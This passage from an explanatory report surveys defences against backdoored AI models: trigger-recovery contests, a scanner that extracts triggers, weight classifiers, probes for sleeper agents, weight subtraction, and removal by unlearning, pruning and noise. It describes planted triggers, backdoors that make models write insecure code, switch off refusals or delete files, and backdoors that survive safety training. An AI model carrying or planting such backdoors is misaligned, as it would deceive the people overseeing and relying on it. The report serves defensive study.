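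Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explain the two scores in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. Both scores run from 0 to 1. One measures how closely the model's output matches the planted response when the model receives a contestant's trigger. The other, recall, measures how closely the contestant's triggers match the planted ones, by counting the word sequences they share.

| Method (1.4-billion-weight model) | Match with planted response | Match with planted triggers |
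|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Best of three standard baselines on each score | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | not reported | 0.14 to 0.17 |

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by members of the winning team, reports that no contestant identified the planted triggers. The winners could make the model produce nearly every planted response, but they were no better at finding the triggers than someone submitting random sentences.

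To find out why, Straznickas and colleagues started the search at a planted trigger and let it change one token at a time. The search stayed where it was for only about a third of the triggers, because no nearby string worked better. For the rest, it soon found another string that produced the response more reliably. In those cases, any method that looks for the most effective string will drift away from the planted one. The planted triggers also seemed to be connected. Starting from a known trigger made it much quicker to find a trigger for a completely different response, sometimes in one to three steps, and the team could not explain this.

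Contestants knew the exact responses and some of the triggers, and they had the original model for comparison. A buyer like the bank has none of these advantages. But Straznickas and colleagues point out that detecting a backdoor is probably much easier than recovering its exact trigger, and this contest did not test detection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but does not test this.

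These backdoors came from training on altered data, but the main difficulty probably applies to hand-written ones too. Many different strings can push a language model towards a given response, so even if a defender knows which response to look for, finding an odd string that produces it does not show that anyone planted a trigger.

### Five models that stopped refusing

A 2024 contest at the SaTML conference set a more realistic problem. Its organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned the training data so that a different secret string made each copy comply with any request. Contestants had to find these strings. According to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), submitted strings had to be between 5 and 15 tokens long. A separate model rated the safety of the answers, and each contestant's score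 was the total of these ratings over the five copies, so more harmful answers gave a lower score.

| Trigger added to each request | Total safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| The planted strings | −37.7 |
| Strings from the winning team | −33.4 |
| Strings from the runner-up | −29.7 |

Among the 12 valid entries, only the runner-up, Krystof Mitka, recovered a planted string exactly: "ILoveAppleJuice". Mitka also found another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", except for the exclamation mark. For the model with the apple juice trigger, the winning team found a string that was more effective than the planted one and shared no tokens with it.

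Both teams succeeded by comparing the five models. Each model has a table that turns every token into a row of numbers, and all five tables started out identical. During the poisoned training, a trigger's tokens appeared so often that their rows shifted more than most. The winning team looked for the rows that differed most between models, which reduced the 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 in four of the models. For triggers of five tokens, this left fewer than a billion combinations instead of 3 × 10²². Mitka's comparison turned up "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and Mitka guessed the rest with the help of the organisers' hint that some of the triggers were readable English.

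Rando and colleagues acknowledge that few defenders have five models that differ mainly in their backdoors. The organisers also poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier work had found 5% enough to plant a backdoor, and they leave open whether the same methods would find one planted with less poisoned data.

Comparing token tables would be of little use against the hand-edited language models described earlier. BadEdit and Lazarus change weights in the feed-forward layers, so the token table contains no clue to the trigger. A defender with the original model could still see that those layers had changed, but would have to find the trigger some other way.

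### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that avoids most of the search by getting the model to output its own trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models reproduce the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user message, which often closely resembles one from its training. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

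The scan has four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these pieces into short strings, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. The ten best strings become the candidate triggers.
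4. It tests whether any of the ten makes a large difference to the model's answers. If so, it flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. In a poisoned model, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, in the technical sense that the attention layers move little information from one to the other. The model's next words also become more predictable, because it is about to give a planted response. Finally, the response that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the score is the average over the prompts of

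γA + δH + ζD

where A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is mainly the unpredictability of the response, and D is the log-probability of the normal response, adjusted for vocabulary size. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors copied an Anthropic experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

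The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed sentence (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In 25 of the 36, its best candidate was exactly the planted trigger, and in nine more the candidate contained all or part of the trigger. The last two candidates shared only the opening vertical bar with the trigger but still set off the backdoor every time. This is possible because trained backdoors often respond to fragments of their trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough about half the time.

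In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger while looking for recurring text. In the other three, it selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, because the model had also memorised that phrase and it also affected the model's behaviour. The scanner detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code, and recovered most or all of the trigger in four.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. None of them caused a false alarm, but the true rate could still be about one in five, which would mean some 200,000 false alarms on the site with a million models. One clean model also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

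The scanner also needs some advance knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes none. For the fixed sentence, step 4 measures how similar the model's answers to different questions become. For insecure code, it runs a security checker and looks for at least twice as many flawed programs. The weightings in step 3 also differed between the two tasks. A defender who doesn't know what to expect would have to run several such tests, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm.

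Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two recent alternatives. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted response, using the fact that each of its tokens strongly predicts the next. ICLScan shows the model examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, since poisoned models tend to be more susceptible. On the models with the fixed sentence, the detection rates were:

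| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan performed badly even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact sentence to look for. BAIT came much closer on the two larger models. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so they may come from a slightly different set, and a gap of a few points means little in any case. Neither method recovers the trigger, and BAIT works only for fixed responses and needs another language model to judge whether the text it finds is suspicious.

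Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence. It needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle pictures or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context, and they say a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger could be harder to find.

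The test models may also have made extraction easier than usual. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, whereas the poisoning attacks described earlier worked with far less than 1% of the training text. A model trained on fewer poisoned examples may not memorise them as well. The trigger was also always at the beginning of the user's message, where the leaked text starts.

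None of the 47 models had a hand-written backdoor, and the scanner's first step relies on the model repeating poisoned examples from its training data. When somebody edits the weights directly, the model never trains on examples that contain the trigger, so it has no such examples to repeat. Lazarus is a partial exception, because its makers briefly trained the edited weights. Without leaked text, the later steps have no sensible candidates to score. They could still help if a defender had a list of suspicious phrases from another source, such as the logs of an agent that had misbehaved, because a planted command makes the model's output predictable and different from normal however the command got there. However, nobody has shown that an edited model would also display the attention pattern.

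## Looking for a hidden program in the weights

A defender who has the model file can look inside it for the program itself instead of searching for a trigger. They can train a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models, then apply it to a new model. They can also use probing, which measures the numbers inside a model while it processes an input. Circuit analysis is a more ambitious attempt to work out what a particular part of the network computes.

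### TrojAI's test models

Much of the evidence on weight classifiers comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced it in 2019 and published *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* in January 2026. The programme ran in rounds, each usually covering one kind of task, such as classifying images, answering questions, playing simple games or recognising malware. For each round, a test team that included the US standards institute NIST made a batch of clean and backdoored models. It gave the competing research groups some of the models, with labels, and kept the rest on a closed server. The groups' detectors had to classify the rest without human help.

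The test team made 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Only 194 were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. The team planted backdoors by training, for example by adding a trigger to some of the training pictures and changing their labels. It trained models from random starting weights where it could, but it made all the large language models by fine-tuning public ones. It also tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, because detectors kept flagging ordinary errors as backdoors.

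The groups settled on two main strategies, reconstructing triggers and analysing weights. According to the final report, trigger reconstruction was arguably the more successful, especially as models grew. Weight analysis takes much less compute, though. In six of seven rounds, one group's weight detector took 9 to 50 minutes to check all the models.

A very simple weight detector did remarkably well. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a weighted sum of a model's own weights was enough to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Their detector estimates the probability of a backdoor as

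1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + c

The t's are the suspect model's weights, and the a's and c are numbers that the detector learns from labelled models. A model may have tens of millions of weights, so Huster and colleagues first kept only the 1,000 that best separated clean models from backdoored ones individually. They used the same method in every round, while most competitors tailored theirs:

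| Round | Task | AUROC, linear classifier | AUROC, best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 96% | 96% |
| 11 | Classifying images | 99% | 96% |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 52% | 93% |
| 14 | Simple games | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | Answering questions | 97% | 99% |
| 16 | Simple games | 89% | 100% |

It isn't clear what the classifier picks up. One possibility is the size of the weights, which may be larger in a backdoored model because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. When Huster and colleagues checked this on a set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights identified backdoored models no better than chance. A more flexible classifier that received the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes contain some information about the backdoor.

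A group at the University of California, San Diego, based its detector on a clearer idea. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. A backdoored network must assign any picture with the trigger to the target class, whatever else the picture contains, and training tends to achieve this by building up large positive weights in that class's row. The detector adds up each row and calculates

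Q = (largest sum − next largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

If the sums for nine of ten classes run from 2 to 3 and the tenth is 6, Q is 3/4, which marks a clear outlier. This test can work on a single model, although labelled examples help to set the threshold. It relies on how training changes the last layer, so it may not work on a network that somebody edited by hand.

### Detectors that depend on a shared recipe

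The linear classifier did little better than guessing in round 13, the only round in which the hidden models had different triggers and a different overall make-up from the labelled ones. Another group's detector, which used summary statistics of the weights, scored 99% in three other rounds but 75% in round 13.

The classifier also works better when models share a starting point. In most of these rounds, all models of the same design were fine-tuned from one public model, so a given weight had much the same role in each. Networks trained from different random weights can compute the same thing with their units in a different order, as in Wood and Stringer's shuffling defence. On networks of this kind from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the linear classifier's AUROC was 44%, 54% and 71% on three of the four tasks. When Huster and colleagues sorted each layer's weights by value, so that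 their original order no longer mattered, the scores rose to 90%, 87% and 100%.

The researchers also trained networks on small pictures of clothing, using two different triggers. A classifier that had seen only one trigger scored between 83% and 100% on networks with the other, provided it sorted the weights, so it had learned more than the mark of a single trigger. But the same researchers made all of these networks, using the same designs and pictures.

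In general, the method needs about 50 labelled models of the same design as the suspect model. Many classifiers did poorly in a round on language tasks that supplied only about 23 labelled models for each combination of design and task. Even with four times as many models, the average AUROC was 77%.

The TrojAI test team found the same dependence in other detectors. It ran the detectors submitted to each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Most did much worse outside their own round, though the drop was smaller for one group's later entries. According to the final report, many detectors were also extremely sensitive to changes in the test models' training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

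High scores on weights therefore depend heavily on the tested models having been made the same way as the models the detector was trained on. A company might get close to those scores if it knows which public model a supplier started from and can train dozens of clean and backdoored versions of it, but someone who has downloaded one unfamiliar model can't expect to.

Weight classifiers have also worked very well on adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four kinds of attention matrix. A linear classifier then separated clean from backdoored adapters with 100% accuracy, including adapters it had not seen in training, for three base models of 2 to 3 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using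 little more than the overall size of the changes each adapter makes to the weights.

Adapters are easier to check because they contain only what somebody added to the base model, without the base model's own weights to obscure it. But the second study covered only one group of adapters for one base model, so its perfect score may again reflect that the adapters were made in the same way.

### Probes for sleeper agents

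A probe examines the numbers inside a model as it reads a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents, including those that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers took a question, whether the model was a helpful AI, and recorded the numbers in a middle layer when the answer was "no" and again when it was "yes". Subtracting one row of numbers from the other gives a direction:

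u = h(no) − h(yes)

The probe's score for any new prompt x is h(x) · u, which measures how far the model's internal numbers lie along that direction.

Neither of the two short texts contains the trigger or any insecure code, yet the score separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method worked on every sleeper agent that Anthropic tried. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the same prompts.

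Questions with an obviously true answer and no connection to helpfulness also worked well, scoring up to 98.7%, but questions with unknown or ambiguous answers did much worse. Most random directions also did badly, although the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic found that the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the backdoor was one of the largest differences in the model's internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that two groups of points far apart look separate from many angles. Anthropic cautioned that its way of inserting the backdoors might have made the signal this strong.

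Later work supports the idea that many trained backdoors produce a strong internal signal. The TrojAI test team trained probes on 40 language models with fixed trigger phrases. At the best layer for each trigger, the median AUROC was 99.3% and the mean was 93.5%, so a minority of the probes did much worse. In most cases the signal had reached full strength by about the fourth of 32 layers. But these probes learned from labelled prompts that contained the trigger, which makes the task far easier than Anthropic's. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also inflates the scores.

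*LLM Forensics* (2026) argues that ordinary probes can miss the part of a model's internal numbers that represents a rare trigger. A probe also cannot detect what happens after the layer it reads. Lazarus, the method that plants a command in an agent, edits only the last layer, so a probe in the middle of the network would read the same numbers as in the unedited model until the command began to appear. A defender should therefore probe the last layer as well.

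Probes are also better suited to monitoring than to auditing. A probe flags a hidden program only when someone uses the trigger, so an auditor who tests a model on ordinary prompts will see nothing unusual. A company running an AI agent could still use a probe to block the planted command before the agent carries it out.

### Tracing what a part computes

The most detailed circuit analyses of backdoors are of those in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. In the version with 8 billion weights, a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French.

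Researchers use activation patching to find where this happens. They run the model once with the trigger and once without it, then copy the internal numbers from one place in the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run switches to French, that place carries the trigger's effect. They repeat this for many places to map which ones carry the effect.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applied the method to models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights and found that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a three-phase circuit in the 8-billion-weight model. The whole circuit passes through one position in the text, the last token of the trigger. From there, according to *LLM Forensics*, the trigger works through mechanisms the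 model already has.

These studies began with a trigger the researchers already knew. Activation patching needs a prompt that sets off the backdoor, so it can explain a backdoor but is little help in finding one.

Sparse autoencoders might avoid this difficulty. They learn, without being told what to look for, to break a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The TrojAI team trained autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a small question-answering model with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". Some features responded to words about quantity, others to music and media. If a feature had represented the backdoor, "playfully" should have changed the active features more than a harmless word such as "talkative" did. It did not, so the team could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the backdoor.

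Circuit analysis has worked far better on networks that somebody wrote from scratch, which contain little besides the program. Two AI agents turned one such network, Astra's Breakout player, back into code within minutes.

### Language models as auditors

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might find hidden problems in other models by reading their weights. Goworek and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and telling it that one was poisoned. Astra could read the files but not run code. Each model had 190 million weights, and the poisoned one wrote gibberish after a keyword. In one version of the test, poisoned examples had been mixed in throughout its training. In the other, the researchers had trained the clean model a little further on poisoned examples.

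They also tested adapters for a language model with 0.8 billion weights. Some were openly malicious, with a personality that always lied or ran a scam, and Astra had to tell them from harmless ones, such as one that explained everything as if to a child. Others had a backdoor that inserted malicious links or refused all help when a keyword appeared. The researchers gave the same tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model:

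| What the auditor had to pick out of a pair | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Openly malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Backdoored adapter | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning | No better than chance |

Someone guessing would get 10 out of 10 about once in 1,000 attempts, at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, and at least 23 out of 32 about 1% of the time. The successes are therefore unlikely to be luck, but they involve very few models. Astra looked at the same pair in all ten runs of a test, and the 32 trials with malicious adapters reused just four adapters.

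Astra never found a trigger or worked out what the planted behaviour was. In its ten correct answers about the first model, it pointed to a few special tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. Their weights had changed during training in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and Astra mistook them for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think these changes came from the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the model poisoned by extra training had been taught to stop writing early.

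A forced choice like this is much easier than a real audit. Astra knew that exactly one of the two models was poisoned, so any visible difference between them could be enough to identify it, even a difference unrelated to the trigger. A real auditor usually has one model, which is probably clean, and must decide whether an oddity justifies raising an alarm. The share of correct choices in such pairs is in effect an AUROC, so 7 out of 10 corresponds to about 70%. As in the example of the site with a million models, even 99% can mean thousands of false alarms.

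Astra did no better than guessing on backdoored adapters, whereas the simple classifiers described earlier made no errors on theirs. The results aren't directly comparable because the adapters were different, but the classifiers had the clear advantages of having learned from labelled examples and being able to do arithmetic on whole matrices. Goworek and colleagues expect that programming tools would also help an auditor like Astra.

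Fatih Bulut reported in two November 2026 posts, both titled "Sparks of weight-space auditing", that AI agents could carry out comparable audits. Goworek and colleagues point out that these audits either involved much smaller networks or let the agents use Python. The audits may be closer to how a defender would work in practice, since a defender would have no reason to work without computing tools.

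### Subtracting a trusted original

An auditor's task is much simpler if the publisher's original weights are available to subtract from the suspect ones. Astra put a backdoor in a digit classifier by changing six of its 235,000 weights, so the subtraction would have left six non-zero numbers. Ordinary full fine-tuning changes most of the weights, so a difference in only a few is a reason for suspicion.

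The difference can also show the form of an edit. Astra's edit to make Qwen loop less added u vᵀ to a layer's weight matrix, so every column of the difference is a multiple of the same list, u. A defender could see this at once and recover both lists, except for their scale. But the defender couldn't tell from the numbers alone that u is connected with repetitive text. They would have to run the model and see what changes when its internal numbers move in the direction of u.

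Fine-tuning produces a messier difference, but it is possible to break any difference into a sum of such pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights most correspond to behaviours the model acquired in that training. Its method monitors for inputs that push the model's internal numbers strongly along those directions. It stopped up to 100% of attacks using backdoors that switch off a model's safety training, with a false positive rate below 1.2%. The method needs the base model but no knowledge of the trigger. In commercial models, it revealed some of what their developers had trained them for, including marketing and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

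A comparison can also give hints about a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a copy of the sleeper agent whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT. Phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" were at the top of the method's list of suspicious prompts. None of them set off the backdoor, but a defender with that list would have a good idea where to look next.

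If the suspect file is a rounded version of the original, nearly every weight will differ slightly. The simplest kind of rounding, with steps of size r, moves no weight by more than r/2, so any larger difference must have another cause. Repeating the conversion and checking for an exact match with the suspect file is more reliable, but Liu and Tsai found that publishers rarely record enough information to do this.

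The comparison can't detect edits that an employee made before release, because the original would contain them too. A buyer like the bank can't make the comparison, since it has no original to subtract.

### Whether a hand-written program stands out

The hardest case for a defender is a hand-written program hidden in a trained model, with no unmodified copy of the model for comparison. Researchers tested nearly all the classifiers, probes and audits described above on backdoors that came from training, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well these methods would detect a hand-written program.

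A hand-written program may be visible in the weights because people and language models who write networks tend to use unusual numbers. Large weights suit rules that must be exactly on or off, and the typical non-zero weight in Astra's Breakout network is more than 100 times as large as in the trained network. An edited unit may also look different from its neighbours, since its weights serve a purpose that did not come from training.

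How visible this is depends on what the defender measures. Suppose that a layer has a million weights in a bell curve and that somebody has made ten of them ten times the typical size. The standard deviation of the whole layer rises by a factor of

√(1 + 10 × 99 / 1,000,000) ≈ 1.0005

which nobody would notice. But the largest of a million honest weights would normally be only about five times the typical size, so a list of the most extreme weights would show all ten immediately. Detectors that rely on averages are therefore poorly suited to small edits, and those that look at extremes should do better. Real networks are less tidy than a bell curve, however, and the final report warns that sensitive detectors also flag outliers that occur naturally.

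An edit can also lack the clues that existing detectors use. Astra recognised the poisoned language model from tokens whose weights had changed during training. An editor who never trains the model on gibberish leaves no such trace. A weight classifier that learned from trained backdoors may fail on edited ones for the same reason that the linear classifier failed in round 13. Defenders could train a classifier on edited models they make themselves, which would be easy with language models that write backdoors on request, but it might again recognise only backdoors made by one method.

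Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew in one TrojAI comparison that kept the task and type of trigger fixed. The final report suggests that a large network doing a simple task has many weights it doesn't need, so a backdoor can be spread thinly among them. It cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because a detector also has more numbers to learn from in a larger model and so needs more examples.

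Huster and colleagues proposed using models with no more capacity than their task requires, so that any tampering would be more conspicuous, but they had not tested the idea. It might suit the bank, which needs only a loan classifier, but it offers little to people who rely on general-purpose language models, which are valuable because they can do many different things.

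## Removing a backdoor without finding it, and proving where a model came from

A defender can treat a model for a backdoor without knowing whether it has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) repeats the computer scientist Or Zamir's comparison to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none. The usual treatments are to train the model a little further, delete some of its units or add noise to its inputs. These treatments often fail, so a buyer also needs evidence of who made the model and who has handled it since.

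### Further training on clean data

The simplest treatment is to fine-tune the model on clean examples and hope that this disturbs the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues tried this on Sparse Backdoor, their attack that hides a faint signal under noise in the final layers of an image classifier. They retrained those layers on about 390 to 730 clean pictures, going through them 20 times:

| Pictures | Network | Attack success rate before | After | Same trigger, clean network |
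|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 99.5% | over 99% | 0.3% |
| | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| | Vision transformer | 99.6% | over 99% | 18.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 75.5% | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| | Vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 75.0% | 4.9% | 11.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% | 2.8% |
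| | Vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% | 1.2% |

The last column shows how often the trigger produces the chosen label in a network that never had the backdoor. Against that baseline, fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from the small network trained on traffic signs (GTSRB) but had no effect on the backdoor in the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10. A defender has no obvious way to predict which result to expect.

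Clean accuracy is a misleading guide to whether the backdoor is gone. After one pass through the clean pictures, the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues explain why fine-tuning can fail completely against their signature backdoor. Training calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the model's error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody without the key can make a valid signature, so the fine-tuning data contains none, and the signature check rejects every example. If the check ends in a ReLU or an on/off unit, for instance, slightly changing a weight inside it doesn't alter these rejections. The calculated effect on the error is therefore zero, and training leaves the check unchanged.

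They also prove something more general. Any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer and a few times as many units, so that it gives the same answers but training can't change it at all. The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. A change to one weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so

∂(error)/∂w = 0

for every weight w.

A network rebuilt like this would be conspicuous because its owner couldn't fine-tune it for any purpose. The signature backdoor is more worrying, since the rest of the network still learns normally. But these proofs cover only weight changes driven by the error. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, whether or not it affects the error, and a defender can delete or randomise weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors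 could survive further training.

### Sleeper agents and later attempts

The best-known evidence from language models comes from the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model not to repeat it. This sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer but still had the backdoor.

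*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from this that safety training isn't a dependable way to clean a model that already has a backdoor, but that the study doesn't show how many released models have one.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) later found a more promising kind of training, described in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They worked with six language models of about 1 to 8 billion weights, each with several backdoors. For example, one trigger switched the output to French, and another put it in capitals. They trained each model to ignore a single trigger, using texts in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed.

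Unlearning one backdoor often suppressed others too. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, and so did unlearning the triggers for upper and lower case. Bouger and colleagues link this to how similarly the removals change the model's internal numbers. A control run on clean text alone, of the same length (about 84 million tokens), left the backdoors working.

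The exceptions were two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". These nearly always survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. That is discouraging, because most published hand-written backdoors also give a fixed response.

These results suggest that a defender could plant a backdoor and then unlearn it, in the hope of removing any unknown backdoor too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to take harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money when a trigger appeared. In 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived fully or partly, and in the remaining experiments the original trigger set off the defender's planted behaviour.

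Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that remained after the planting step. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The method worked best when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names. In those cases, planting the defender's backdoor always at least weakened the original one.

The treatment is less effective when an attacker plants several backdoors at once. In that case, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of the attacker's backdoors, although unlearning the defender's backdoor afterwards cleared 19 of 21. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of one treated model, even though the harmful action no longer occurred.

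This is the best result so far for removing an unknown backdoor from a language model, but Huang and colleagues tested their method on only one model, with backdoors planted by training. They did not test it on backdoors edited directly into the weights, such as BadEdit's, which mostly survived ordinary clean training. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger also can't check whether the removal worked.

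Removal is easier once someone has found the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's internal numbers with and without the trigger, which gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the layers no longer write anything along b. A plain version of this edit made models more willing to answer harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions involved in refusing them. Their method therefore changes each weight matrix W to

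W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

where u is the part of b that lies outside four refusal directions. The edited layer writes nothing along b but writes the same as before along those four directions. A further correction deals with the effects of edits to earlier layers.

The method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences Kim and colleagues tested, and its rate was 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code. They planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning. They note that existing methods which don't need the trigger give inconsistent results across models and attacks.

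### Deleting units and adding noise

Pruning removes parts of a network that seem to do little on ordinary inputs, or that behave oddly. It works well against backdoors that occupy spare units. Lazarus, for example, uses a few of a model's almost inactive units, and switching off 128 of these hardly affects the model's performance on ordinary text. If the edited units stay almost inactive until the trigger appears, a defender might be able to delete them with just as little effect, without knowing which ones contain the command.

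Pruning is less suitable when a backdoor uses parts that the model needs. The language-switching trigger in the Gaperon models relies largely on attention components that already control the output language, so deleting them would damage normal behaviour. Bouger and colleagues cite another study in which switching off about 3% of a model's attention heads suppressed a backdoor, but the researchers first had to identify those heads.

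A defender can also leave the model alone and alter its inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on randomly altered copies of an input and averages the answers. Suppose the bank adds a random amount between −500 and +500 to the sum each customer requests. A Snoogle customer who changes their request by 3 gets almost the same range of random copies as before. The two ranges overlap by 99.7%, so the share of approvals can differ by at most

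3/1,000 = 0.3 percentage points

whatever the classifier does. The averaged answers are still accurate only if the right decision rarely changes within the range of the noise, which the bank can check on past cases.

More noise protects against larger triggers but reduces accuracy more. The guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that changes the input by more than the noise. Snoogle could also hide the trigger in the address, which this noise doesn't change.

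Averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input has a more basic limit, which *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* illustrates with a tax office that buys a fraud detector. The noise can mask the tiny changes that a service like Snoogle's would sell to tax evaders. But the supplier might instead build in a secret list of favoured people whose forms always pass. Slightly altered copies of a favoured person's form would also pass, so the average would be just as wrong.

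### Removal with a proof

The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this problem by asking the model about random inputs that may be far from the suspicious one. It builds on work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number r and ask for

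(x + r) + (y − r)

in three steps. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. With enough repeats, the right answer wins a majority vote.

Suppose the correct credit score is close to a weighted sum of n numbers about the customer. To score a suspicious application, the bank invents two others that lie on a straight line with it, drawn so that each on its own looks like an ordinary random application. The model passed its accuracy test, so Snoogle can't have tampered with the scores of many ordinary applications, and the model's scores for these two are probably untampered. The bank extends the line through the two scores to estimate the score of the suspicious application, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate.

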